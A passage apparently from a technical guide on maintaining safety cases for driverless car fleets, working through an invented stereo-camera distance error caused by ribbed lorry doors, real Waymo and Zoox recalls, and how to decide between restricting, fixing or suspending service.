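A month without alerts therefore doesn't show that nobody tried. The object that ten cars pass has a 1.3 percent chance of being noticed at a threshold of four. If someone set it up 50 times, the company would have about an even chance of seeing no cluster (0.987^50 = 0.52). The company can test its indicators by inserting false distances into copies of its logs and counting how many the indicators catch. If they catch few, a month without alerts is only weak evidence that there were no attempts.

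Past mileage provides less assurance than it seems to. After 52 million km without a known attempt, the usual calculation puts the rate below one per 17 million km with 95 percent confidence (52 ÷ 3). That calculation assumes that the system and its use don't change, as a contributor to the System Safety mailing list points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The assumption no longer holds once an attacker has read *Illusion of Depth*.

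## Investigating unexplained events in the fleet

A field anomaly is an event or pattern in the operating fleet that the safety case did not predict. Suppose the invented company has one on Tuesday 20 October, while D1, D2 and D3 are still open. Ten of its cars drive down the same street between 5:00 and 6:30 p.m. Two of the three cars with the newer stereo camera brake hard, and five of the seven with the older one record conflicting distance readings from their sensors. Seven alerts in one place exceed any threshold the company would have chosen, so someone has to find out what happened.

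### From the alert to an explanation

Investigators should save the raw sensor data first because the cars will soon overwrite it. If each car produces 0.5 GB a second, the fleet produces about 59 million GB a week, which is too much to store. Saving 30 seconds around each of 1,000 weekly alerts takes only 15,000 GB. Investigators also need the recordings from the three cars that passed without an alert, which someone has to request by hand the same evening.

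Compressed video is a poor substitute for raw data because compression discards the fine detail that stereo matching depends on, so a replay may not reproduce the error. Regulation 155 requires vehicles to supply data for investigating attacks, but it lets the manufacturer decide how much raw data to supply.

Engineers then replay the recordings through the software version each car was running. If the replay gives the same wrong distance, the cause is probably in the scene or the software, and a loose cable is unlikely. In this case, the replay gives the same stereo camera distance of 13 m to the back of a parked lorry, which the LiDAR correctly placed at 20 m. The lorry's rear doors have evenly spaced vertical ribs.

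Every sensor error is worth recording, even when the car drove correctly. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give an example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the car should fail to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. The chance of two sensors missing the same pedestrian within the next 1,000 encounters would then be about 1 percent, so investigators who found such a case should question whether the misses are independent before attributing it to chance.

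Comparing cars narrows down the cause:

| Which cars, where and when | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One car, in many places | A fault in that car, such as a misaligned camera |
| Many cars, in many places, since a software release | The new software |
| Many cars, in one place, for weeks | A lasting condition, such as a glass building |
| Many cars, in one place, with a sudden start and end | A temporary object, which someone may or may not have put there on purpose |

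The lorry belongs in the last row. An inspector reaches the street at eight in the evening and finds it gone. Meanwhile, someone should stop the depot from washing the ten cars, because washing could remove or alter evidence on a lens, such as a scratch, a strip of tape or a film of dirt.

The company traces the lorry, which delivers to a shop there every Tuesday, and tries to reproduce the event. A few more drives down the street without braking would prove little. In the earlier track tests, cars with the newer camera braked needlessly in 2 of 30 passes. At that rate, there is about a 50 percent chance of no braking in ten passes ((28/30)¹⁰ = 0.50), and the company would need 44 passes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It therefore hires a lorry of the same type for the track. Cars with the newer camera brake hard in 12 of 30 passes when the lorry's doors are visible,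 and in none of 30 when a plain board covers them.

Finally, the engineers search the recordings saved with earlier alerts. They find nine more hard stops behind ribbed doors across the city in the past eight weeks. Nobody had noticed them because each was one of about a thousand alerts that week, and braking behind a real lorry looks reasonable in a log.

### Why the claim fails whatever the cause

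C1.1, the claim about distances, failed because the lorry appeared 7 m closer than it was, even though nobody attacked these cars. If someone had projected the same ribs onto a plain door, the error and the braking would have been the same. The company should therefore add the event to D1 and D2 on the first evening, before anyone knows the cause.

If a vandal paints over a lens, that counts against C1.1, the claim about measuring distance, because C1.1 has no exception for vandalism. An engineer might find this unfair. The company can add an exception, but it then has to argue separately that a car with a painted lens still behaves safely. Events outside the ODD need similar treatment. They don't contradict a claim that applies only inside the ODD, but they cast doubt on the company's ability to keep its cars there.

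If C2 allowed ten needless hard stops a year, the two on 20 October would count toward that limit regardless of cause, but they would not refute C2.

Intent matters for predicting what happens next and for choosing where to start on a remedy.

| Cause | Expected recurrence | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | In the same car until someone repairs it, and in others with the same part | The workshop |
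| Natural condition | As often as cars meet it, so past driving is a fair guide | Perception software or the ODD |
| Prank or protest | Rises and falls with publicity | How the car responds and recovers |
| Attack | Whenever the attacker chooses, and more often if it works | Sensors and fusion, with the security team and perhaps the police |
| Unknown | The worst of the above that the evidence allows | More investigation, with the defeater still open |

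Ribbed lorries caused nine stops in eight weeks, so they will probably cause about one a week until the company fixes the software. If a person with a projector had caused those stops, the company could predict very little from the count, because that person might lose interest or post a video that many others imitate.

The lorry also exposes a weakness in the evidence for C2, which is a count of needless hard braking during test driving. The company opens an undercutting defeater, D5: "Unless the test drives met too few lorries with ribbed doors". D4, which concerns the effort an attacker needs, doesn't change.

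### How operators monitor their fleets

Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Their example of field monitoring is a dedicated team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. In such a manoeuvre, an ADS that cannot continue brings the vehicle to a safer state, usually a stop. If the manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, criteria written in advance require an immediate shutdown of operations there.

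Werling and colleagues caution that they sacrificed some realism in their examples for clarity. They report that the system is operating within expected norms but give no counts, so it is hard to tell how well the monitoring works. Their reasons for monitoring are still convincing: developers may have overlooked a hazard, real conditions may differ from the assumptions, and the mix of situations may shift, possibly because automated cars are now on the road. Deliberate interference is a good example of such a shift, since people had little reason to confuse a car's sensors when a human was driving.

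Reviewing only minimal risk manoeuvres would not be enough for the invented fleet. The cars that braked for the lorry drove on afterwards, so a team doing this would never have looked at that street.

Some monitoring doesn't depend on perception. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled software in May 2025 that could lose track of a person lying right beside a stopped car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox mentions a parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. A pattern that misleads a camera would not affect such a system, but the system can only report an impact after it happens.

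People outside the company also notice problems with its vehicles. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district documenting 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. An operator should log complaints from schools, police and residents alongside its own alerts and look for the matching recordings.

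### Cones, school buses, floods and smoke

The best-documented interference with robotaxis began in July 2023, when a group called Safe Street Rebel started putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco. The method required no research, and in a video the group told viewers to check that the car was empty and said that anyone could do it (Fortune, 2023). The group was protesting before a state vote on expanding the services of Waymo and its rival Cruise.

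KQED, a local public broadcaster, described a car with a cone on its bonnet flashing its lights and then staying still. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the cars stayed stuck until a technician reset them, and the group boasted of trapping drivers by stalling two cars at opposite ends of a block. The activists told Mission Local, a neighbourhood news site, that company crews could arrive within ten minutes. Stopping was arguably the right response to an object on the bonnet, so a claim like C1 held, but the assumption that a stopped car is safe and will soon be out of the way did not.

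Most other public evidence comes from recalls. A manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA in a Part 573 report, which includes a chronology. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars drive.

Waymo's slowest case involved collisions with chains and gates across the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. The final update reached the whole fleet that December, and Waymo decided on a recall in May 2025.

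The school-bus investigation moved faster. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Field monitoring found the event, and engineers then linked a rise in the rate of such events to an August software release. The release had changed how the software predicted what others would do, so it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

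Finding a cause that fits the first events does not prove that it was the only cause. Waymo updated every car by 17 November, but *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the Austin district had counted five more incidents that month after Waymo announced its changes. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo reported deploying it, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

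On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed, so an investigator who checked only the perception software would have found nothing wrong. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. It decided on a recall four days later but was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

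Keeping cars out of closed freeway lanes has been harder. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had updated the software in all its driverless cars.

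The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo released an update on 6 November, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later (Rivers, 2026; Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the closed-lane recall, after a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer.

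Zoox's smoke recall is the clearest example of a company acting on one event. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reports that an empty car drove into heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with remote guidance. Zoox found no similar event in its records, but it released new software to all 105 affected cars on 15 July.

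However, its search covered only its own fleet. The head of NHTSA wrote to driverless car companies that the agency had documented several robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). An event that appears only once in one company's records may be common across the industry.

The claims in this table are paraphrases, since the companies' own wording is not public.

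| Case | Claim that failed | What changed | Time from the first known event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, 2023 | A stopped car soon gets out of the way | A technician reset each car | From about ten minutes per car |
| Chains and gates | The car avoids obstacles | Software | Just over two years to a fleet-wide update |
| School buses | The car waits for a stopped school bus | Software | 56 days to a fleet-wide update, but violations continued |
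| Flooded road | The car stops for water it cannot cross | Operating limits | Same day; final fix pending in May 2026 |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | The car stays out of closed lanes | Operating limits, then software | 79 days to a fleet-wide update |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | The same | No freeway driving | About seven weeks to the recall; no final fix by late November |
| Smoke | The car detects and responds to heavy smoke | Operating limits, then software | 25 days |

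A fleet may be no more dangerous than human drivers even if a claim of this kind fails. Rivers notes Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on that recall. But the fleet-wide figure is no reason to leave the narrower claim marked as true.

### Two opposite mistakes

The incident on the evening of 20 October looked very much like an attack. A repeating pattern on the back of a vehicle caused the error, as in *Illusion of Depth*. The error began suddenly in one street, and the object had gone by the time the inspector arrived.

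These clues are weaker than they seem because harmless causes are so much more common. Suppose one cluster in 50 is an attack, and that the object disappears before anyone arrives in 80 percent of attacks and 20 percent of harmless clusters. Finding an empty street then raises the probability of an attack from 2 percent to only about 7.5 percent:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.075

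Waymo attributed a suspicious-looking cluster of events involving seven of its cars in the Bay Area to its software, which had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise a construction zone, or both. Someone who had just read an attack paper might have suspected that a prankster had moved the cones.

Needless braking is just as ambiguous, since either an attack or a software fault can cause it. NHTSA investigated Zoox over collisions that all involved vulnerable road users, three of them with injuries. In its March 2025 recall, Zoox acknowledged that its software could wrongly anticipate a collision and brake too hard. If Zoox had blamed an attacker instead, the fault would have remained in the software.

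A company has some incentive to blame an attacker, because that makes it look like a victim and may help it argue that the vehicle's design didn't cause the harm. But in the invented case, the cars would still have braked for ribbed lorries even if the police had arrested someone with a projector.

Mistaking an attack for a glitch is probably the more common danger, because reviewers see so many harmless alerts. An investigator who finds an empty street might blame low sun and close the case. The company would then estimate the chance of a recurrence from how often the sun had been low in the past, delete the recordings and never tell its security team. If the attacker came back, the next investigator would have no earlier recordings to compare with the new ones.

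Both mistakes do less damage if the company opens defeaters based on what the car did, as with D1 and D2 here. It can then require evidence for either label. The label "attack" should require a recovered object, an image of the pattern or some trace of a person, along with a reason to think the act was deliberate. The label "glitch" should require a replay or a reproduction that explains the error. Without evidence for either label, the cause is unknown and the defeater stays open.

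### Has anyone confirmed a perception attack in public service?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using a perception attack of the kind researchers publish against a vehicle in public service. None of the recall reports described here lists deliberate interference as a cause. The cone incidents come closest, but the cones were real objects, and the cars did not have to misidentify them to stop. Open vandalism, such as a crowd's destruction of a Waymo car in San Francisco (Fortune, 2024), is a different problem and needs little investigation.

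The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because public records would rarely reveal an attempt. The 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 caused no collisions, so a crash database would have missed them all. Even some collisions do not have to be reported under NHTSA's crash reporting order, including one of the four in the Zoox braking investigation. In the five Waymo and Zoox reports on chains, school buses, floods, construction zones and smoke, the cause field is blank or marked "not reported". Some explain the cause elsewhere on the form, but readers cannot tell whether anyone checked for interference.

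Operators have much better data, at least for cameras. Whatever misleads a camera has to pass through the lens, so the raw images should contain it even if, for example, an attacker used a projector and switched it off before an inspector arrived. LiDAR attacks are harder to investigate because many units output only processed points and keep no record of the light they received. A false echo can then look like a real one, and the best clue may be a conflict with the camera or radar data.

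These recordings help only if the car saves them and someone reviews them. Suppose half of all attack attempts trigger an alert, reviewers examine one alert in five closely, and they recognise the interference half the time. The operator would confirm 5 percent of attempts (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). After 20 attempts, the chance that it had confirmed none would still be 36 percent (0.95²⁰).

Intent is harder to establish than the effect. The car's cameras may have filmed someone setting up the object, or investigators may find the same object in several places, which would suggest intent. Safe Street Rebel made its intent easy to establish by publishing its own videos. If an attacker is more discreet, an operator might prove that a pattern misled its cars but never learn whether anyone meant it to.

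## Deciding what to do with vehicles in service

Three of the defeaters that the invented company opened for *Illusion of Depth* are due for a decision on 30 October. The tests sustained D1 (wrong distances) for the whole fleet, and D2 (needless hard braking) and D3 (fusion software that follows the wrong distance) for the 300 cars with the newer camera. Even without an attacker, ribbed lorry doors caused eleven needless hard stops in about eight weeks. If C2 allows ten a year, those stops already exceed its limit. The engineers expect a fix to take six weeks.

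### Six possible responses

The company can combine several of these responses.

| Response | Takes effect | Reason to choose it | What the company must argue again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | On signature | The harm is mild or rare, or every remedy does more harm | The overall claim, with the risk included |
| Watch more closely | Hours to days | The attack may not work on these cars, or nobody may try it | Nothing at first, though a new indicator needs a claim and a threshold |
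| Restrict the ODD | Hours | The cars keep driving where the evidence is good | All five claims, plus a new one that the cars stay within the limits |
| Change the software | Weeks | It can remove the cause without a workshop visit | C1.1, C1.2, C2 and anything else that relies on the changed software |
| Change the sensors | Months | Software can't recover what a sensor never recorded | All claims about perception, and C3, because other attacks may work on the new sensor |
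| Suspend the service | Minutes to hours | The harm could be severe and nothing else works in time | That the cars can get off the road safely, and later that they can return |

Accepting the risk is the quickest response and the easiest to abuse. The company could reasonably accept a needless stop at walking pace in its own depot, but it would struggle to justify accepting one at 40 km/h with a bus behind the vehicle.

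Closer monitoring suits the pulsed-light attack because the camera supplier hasn't yet confirmed whether the fleet's cameras are susceptible. It is a poor response to D2 because the company already knows that the cars brake, and monitoring would only show how often.

The company can't restrict the ODD to keep its cars away from lorries with ribbed doors, but it can cap their speed at 40 km/h, the speed of its track tests, so that they don't drive faster than the evidence covers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driverless car has no human to keep it inside its ODD, so enforcing the limits has to be part of the safety argument. The cap also changes the traffic around the cars. More drivers will overtake them, and evidence from faster driving is little help in assessing that.

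The company could also replace the newer cameras with the original model, for which it already has test results. This would help with D2 and D3 only if further tests confirm the original camera's clean record, and it wouldn't resolve D1.

Suspending the service can cause harm if the cars stop wherever they are. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings, one of which the operator's side blamed on an overloaded phone network. They also describe 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work. A better plan is to let the cars finish their trips and drive to the depot, unless it is unsafe for them to keep driving.

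### Changing the software without losing the evidence

A programmer who adds a rule for repeating patterns to a traditional matching algorithm can show a reviewer which lines have changed, but retraining a perception model adjusts numbers that the model uses for every image. Engineers therefore can't assume that the new model detects cyclists as well as the old one did, even if they only added pictures of lorry doors to the training data. The existing test reports are still accurate for the old model, but they don't cover the new one.

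The engineers can still use some of the evidence. The surveyed distances behind C1.1 are still correct, and the old recordings can be replayed through the new model. Tests of the LiDAR alone also remain valid if its software hasn't changed. But the engineers need to repeat the whole-vehicle tests for C1 and C2, at least in part.

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests on a new version to find out what the changes broke. Engineers need to compare the old and new models obstacle by obstacle, because a model with fewer total errors can still make new ones. Suppose the old model misplaced 20 of 10,000 recorded obstacles and the new one misplaces 15. The new model may have corrected 13 of the old errors and introduced 8 new ones (20 − 13 + 8 = 15). If all eight new errors involve cyclists at night, the company shouldn't release the new model.

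They also need to decide which tests to repeat first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of a safety case an update affects and uses preassigned cost labels to decide which evidence to regenerate first. For the invented company, replays cost little, so it can run them first and reject a bad model before booking the track.

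C1.2 may be the most expensive claim to argue again. Werling and colleagues calculate that, in their three-sensor example, assuming the sensors fail independently cuts the test data needed by a factor of 100. A company that had relied on this assumption would lose that reduction if an attack misled two sensors at once.

The six weeks might consist of one week to change and retrain the model, one for replay and simulation, two for bench and track tests, one for review and one for a staged release. Fifty cars would get the update first. Together they drive 50,000 km in a week, which is enough to catch a gross error, but a week without a problem rules out only problems more frequent than about one in 17,000 km (50,000 ÷ 3).

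Waymo uses a readiness review to decide whether a configuration may go into service. According to Favarò and colleagues, a missed target delays approval and triggers immediate work to judge how urgent the problem is. The review also covers whether the company can monitor the cars and respond to events in real time. If an update fixes a known weakness, delaying it leaves cars driving with that weakness. Where UN Regulation 156 on software updates applies, the manufacturer must also check whether the update affects the vehicle's type approval and, if so, go back to the approval authority.

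Companies would like to shorten this process. Johansson and Zhang (2024) argue that driving software with frequent releases needs a complete assurance case built into continuous integration, the automated process that assembles and tests each change. The Swedish research project *VerSACE*, at KTH, is developing a method for this. Automation would help most with replays and simulation, but it can't do much about track time, which takes two of the six weeks here.

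### How the argument changes after release

Loba and colleagues divide the life of a safety argument into three phases. In baselining, a company adopts a template that fits many vehicles. In evolution, it adapts the template to one vehicle by filling in placeholders, removing parts that don't apply and adding missing ones, until the argument is ready for deployment. Continuous maintenance begins when the vehicles enter service, and the argument can then change in three ways.

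The smallest change to a safety case is to recalibrate an assumption, such as the threshold of a safety performance indicator. A structural update changes the argument itself, for instance because the company has restricted the operational design domain or replaced a sensor. If the problem lies in the safety case template, the company also makes what Loba and colleagues call a meta-structural update, which benefits later vehicles too.

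The worked example is an automated lorry that must not drive in heavy snow. The template included claims that the lorry measures its conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its operational design domain (ODD), but the team had to add a claim that it then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the lorry misses heavy snow too often in service, the company might only need to adjust the threshold, or it might have to restrict the ODD or change the sensors.

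The invented company needs a structural update that adds a claim about obstacles that carry repeating patterns. Recalibrating C2 by raising its limit from ten needless stops a year to eighty would only hide a fault that the engineers have reproduced on a track. Loba and colleagues expect many early SPI violations to call for recalibration and no structural change, which is reasonable when a threshold was a guess. The company should probably change its template as well, because nothing in it led anyone to ask about such patterns.

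Field evidence is the main trigger for updates in this life cycle. Loba and colleagues also list other triggers: new standards, laws and best practices, and new safety mechanisms that follow road incidents. They don't list published attacks, although a paper describing one could count as the "gained knowledge" they mention in general terms.

An operator should add attack papers to the list of triggers and use each paper to search old recordings. Preferring field evidence makes sense because it comes from the company's own cars on the roads they use, but a company that waited for it would have started work on 20 October, five weeks after *Illusion of Depth* appeared. Cars had been stopping hard behind ribbed lorries since about late August, but nobody recognised the significance of those stops until engineers knew what to search for.

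Other researchers want software to do more of the updating. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes safety cases that support proactive safety management throughout a system's life. Habli's slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe the cycle of identifying sources of doubt, monitoring data about them, analysing how the data affect confidence, and responding. One sample rule removes a branch of the argument when traffic becomes denser than the branch assumed. Another gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a set level.

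The method of Loba and colleagues mainly organises people's work, while a dynamic safety case is meant to calculate confidence continuously. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, describe three ways a safety case can be dynamic: people or software can monitor it, assess it and update it. They found few practical applications ten years after the original proposal. They apply the idea to cobots, which are robots that work beside people and have safety features such as limits on force and speed. Perception attacks would be harder to monitor, because a cobot can measure its own speed directly, while a car has no sensor that detects attempts to mislead it.

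A calculation on C2 shows how automatic updating can go wrong. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give a rule for revising an estimated event rate:

new rate = (earlier events + new events) ÷ (earlier exposure + new exposure)

The limit of ten stops in 52 million km is equivalent to about 1.5 in 8 million km. The fleet had eleven, which triggers a revision under the rule. The new rate is (10 + 11) ÷ (52 + 8) = 0.35 per million km, or 18 a year. At the pace of the last eight weeks, however, the fleet would have about 72 a year. The rule pools old and new data as if the rate were fairly constant, so older data dilute a sudden change.

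Herd and Heinemann (2026) partly solve this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. Their method uses recent windows of data and cuts confidence promptly after an SPI violation. They demonstrated it in a simulation of a car detecting construction cones. But the method also raises confidence whenever there are no violations. Nobody at the invented company noticed a violation between 14 September and 20 October, so such a rule could have raised confidence in C1.1 for five weeks after a paper had cast doubt on it.

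*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* warns of a similar effect called practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and the absence of incidents hides the growing risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds practical obstacles, including too much live data and a lack of common standards for handling it. The invented company would do better to let software flag claims and assign tasks, and leave changes to the argument to people. When someone opens a defeater, the software should also stop a week without incidents from raising confidence in the affected claim.

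### Six million kilometres

If a fleet drives 1 million km a week and a fix takes six weeks, the fleet will drive 6 million km on the old software. Suppose that once every 1 million to 10 million km, a car encounters an object set up to mislead it. Count each encounter as one attempt, and suppose one attempt in five succeeds.

| | Low attempt rate | High attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per attempt | 10 million km | 1 million km |
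| Attempts in six weeks | 0.6 | 6 |
| Unsafe events at 20% success | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one event, if events are independent | 11% | 70% |

The success rate is also a guess, but the company has some data on it from track tests and no comparable data on the attempt rate. In those tests, cars with the newer camera braked needlessly in 7 percent of passes behind the company's patterned board and in 40 percent behind ribbed doors.

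Denney and colleagues propose decision rules that compare the revised risk with a target. If the risk has risen but is still below the target, the operator improves its safeguards or accepts the risk. If it is above the target, the operator stops operating. Suppose the invented company's target is at most one unsafe event in 10 million km, or 0.6 in six weeks. Under these rules, the company can keep its cars driving at the low attempt rate but must stop at the high rate. The threshold between the two decisions is three attempts in six weeks, or one per 2 million km.

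The company can't tell from its records whether the rate of attempts is above or below that threshold. The fleet has driven about 6.6 million km since the paper appeared, with no confirmed attempts. If the company would have confirmed every attempt, the rate is below one per 2.2 million km with 95 percent confidence (6.6 ÷ 3), which is barely under the threshold. If it would have confirmed only 5 percent of them, the rate could be as high as nine per million km (3 ÷ (6.6 × 0.05)).

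The harm would also come in bursts, since 40 cars could pass the same object beside a busy street in a day. The high rate of one attempt a week is equivalent to one such object every 40 weeks, which gives about a 14 percent chance of one appearing during the six weeks. That object would cause about eight unsafe events in a day (40 × 0.2). The company can prevent some of them by automatically closing a street to its cars after the second hard stop there.

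Suspending the service avoids this risk, but people still have to travel. Suppose human drivers cover the whole 6 million km instead and seriously injure one more person per 60 million km than the fleet would without attacks. Suspension then causes 0.1 additional serious injuries on average. If one unsafe event in ten seriously injures someone, keeping the fleet on the road causes between 0.012 and 0.12. The choice again depends on the attempt rate, but the threshold is now five attempts in six weeks, or one per 1.2 million km. Suspension causes fewer serious injuries above that rate and more below it.

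The line moves further if passengers don't all switch to cars. Koopman and Widen note that public transport is much safer than human driving and that robotaxis may draw passengers away from it. If half of the distance shifts to buses and trains, and these cause no extra injuries, suspension leads to only 0.05 serious injuries, and the line is at one attempt per 2.4 million km. But an operator would have a stronger case for continuing service if its cars were as much safer than human drivers as Waymo reports its own to be. None of these figures include the passengers who can't drive and would lose their trips altogether.

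Koopman and Widen object to deciding by net risk alone. They list risk transfer and negligence among the complications, and observe that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall benefit when it pursues a defect. Their objection is strong here because a cyclist hit because of a weakness the company knew about gains nothing from other people's safe trips. Net risk is still worth considering, because a company that ignores it could withdraw a fairly safe service over a very small risk.

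The company could withdraw only the 300 cars with the newer camera and test the others more thoroughly. Running 300 passes for each error (placing the obstacle too close and placing it too far away) would take about 30 hours at three minutes a pass.

| During the six weeks | Distance | Success rate | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cars drive | 6 million km | 20% | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| Only the 700 with the original camera drive, after 30 clean passes per error | 4.2 million km | Up to 9.5% for each error | Up to 0.04 to 0.4 |
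| The same cars drive, after 300 clean passes per error | 4.2 million km | Up to 1% for each error | Up to 0.004 to 0.04 |
| No cars drive | 0 | None | 0 |

Each of the last two columns counts only one kind of error. With 300 clean passes, the company is far below its limit of 0.6 even at the high attempt rate. It still doesn't know how often people will try the attack, but within the assumed range, the attempt rate no longer changes the decision. If the original camera fails some of the passes, the company has a good reason to withdraw those cars too.

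This is probably the best choice for the invented company. It loses 30 percent of its capacity for six weeks, but D2 and D3 stand only for the 300 cars it withdraws. If the company also concludes that it has a safety defect, American law requires it to report the defect within five working days, even if the restrictions work well.

### An argument for the weeks before the fix

Loba and colleagues write that "at no point should there be an invalid argument post-deployment". ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has a similar standard in its guide for inspectors, which is that a complete and satisfactory safety case contains no false claims.

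Taken literally, the invented company broke this rule on its first day of service, because its cameras could confuse one stripe with the next even before the paper revealed it. Denney and colleagues attribute this reasoning to the traditional, static view of safety cases, in which an argument that needs updating in service was invalid from the start. Nobody can promise to have no undiscovered errors, so a more useful version of the rule is that a company shouldn't keep its cars on the road based on a claim it knows to be false or unsupported.

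Between the day the company opened D1 to D3 and the decision on 30 October, its cars drove 6.4 million km, more than they would drive during the fix. From publication to 11 December, when the last car was updated, 88 days passed and the cars drove about 12.6 million km. Without any restrictions, the estimated number of unsafe events for the whole period doubles to between 0.25 and 2.5. The company should therefore have written an interim argument in September, when it had the doubts but no test results, and replaced it in October.

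An interim argument supports a narrower claim for a limited time. ONR's guide accepts safety cases of this kind, for instance for a temporary modification to a plant. It expects a safety case to state how long it is valid, which limits the operator must observe, which options the operator considered and where the weaknesses are. For the invented fleet on 30 October, the interim argument should contain at least the following:

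- A narrower overall claim: the 700 cars with the original camera are acceptably safe at up to 40 km/h until 11 December.
- The claims it no longer uses. C1.1 is false for repeating patterns, so C1 has to rest on the track results for the whole car.
- The known weaknesses, such as the lack of tests in rain and the unknown attempt rate.
- The rejected options, with reasons. Suspending all cars, for example, would move 4.2 million km of trips elsewhere to avoid a very small estimated risk.
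- The limits on the cars, and the name of the person who checks that every car has them.
- The events that end the argument early, such as a collision behind a patterned obstacle, a failed track pass or a confirmed attempt.
- What happens on 11 December if the fix isn't ready. The cars should stop unless a named person approves a new argument.

D1 to D3 stay open throughout because a speed limit and a smaller fleet don't correct the distance error. Their age should also keep counting.

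The greatest danger is that the company renews the interim argument every six weeks and never finishes the fix. Six weeks without an unsafe event would be weak evidence for renewal. Even if all the cars kept driving, the chance of no unsafe event in that time would be 30 percent at the high attempt rate and 89 percent at the low rate. A renewal should therefore require new test results or a further restriction.

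### What an assessor can check

A company can produce all of these documents and still have unsafe cars. A British air force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

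In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, said that outside companies did all the work on the safety case and that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft took part. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the one that killed the crew, had not been properly closed or mitigated. He called the result "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming that the system was safe.

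Haddon-Cave also criticised auditors for examining the process and ignoring the substance. An assessor of a driverless fleet could make the same mistake by confirming only that the company has a procedure for reading papers. Four further checks would help the assessor examine the substance.

The assessor can measure the time from a paper's publication to disposition. Measuring from the date the company found the paper would make a company that finds papers late look fast. The time could be 8 days for D4, which needed only a new feasibility score, and will be at least 88 days for D1 to D3. A short time can be a bad sign, because the quickest way to close a defeater is a careless test that fails to reproduce the attack.

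The average time to disposition must be reported with the age of open defeaters. If a company closes ten defeaters in seven days each and leaves an eleventh open for 200 days, its average is still seven days, because the average includes only closed defeaters. The assessor should ask for the oldest open defeater under each claim and how the company is operating its vehicles while that defeater remains open.

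The assessor can judge whether the sorting was honest from the reasons given for rejecting papers. A good reason is specific enough to check, such as "the fleet has no thermal cameras", which the assessor can compare with the parts list. "Not relevant" is not enough. The assessor should also look for rejections that a later software update or new sensor has made doubtful.

The assessor should trace a random sample of recent attack papers through the company's records. The sample has to come from conference programmes and preprint servers, because the company's own list omits any papers the company missed. If the company has overlooked a fifth of the relevant papers, a sample of ten has an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it has overlooked a tenth, the chance is 65 percent.

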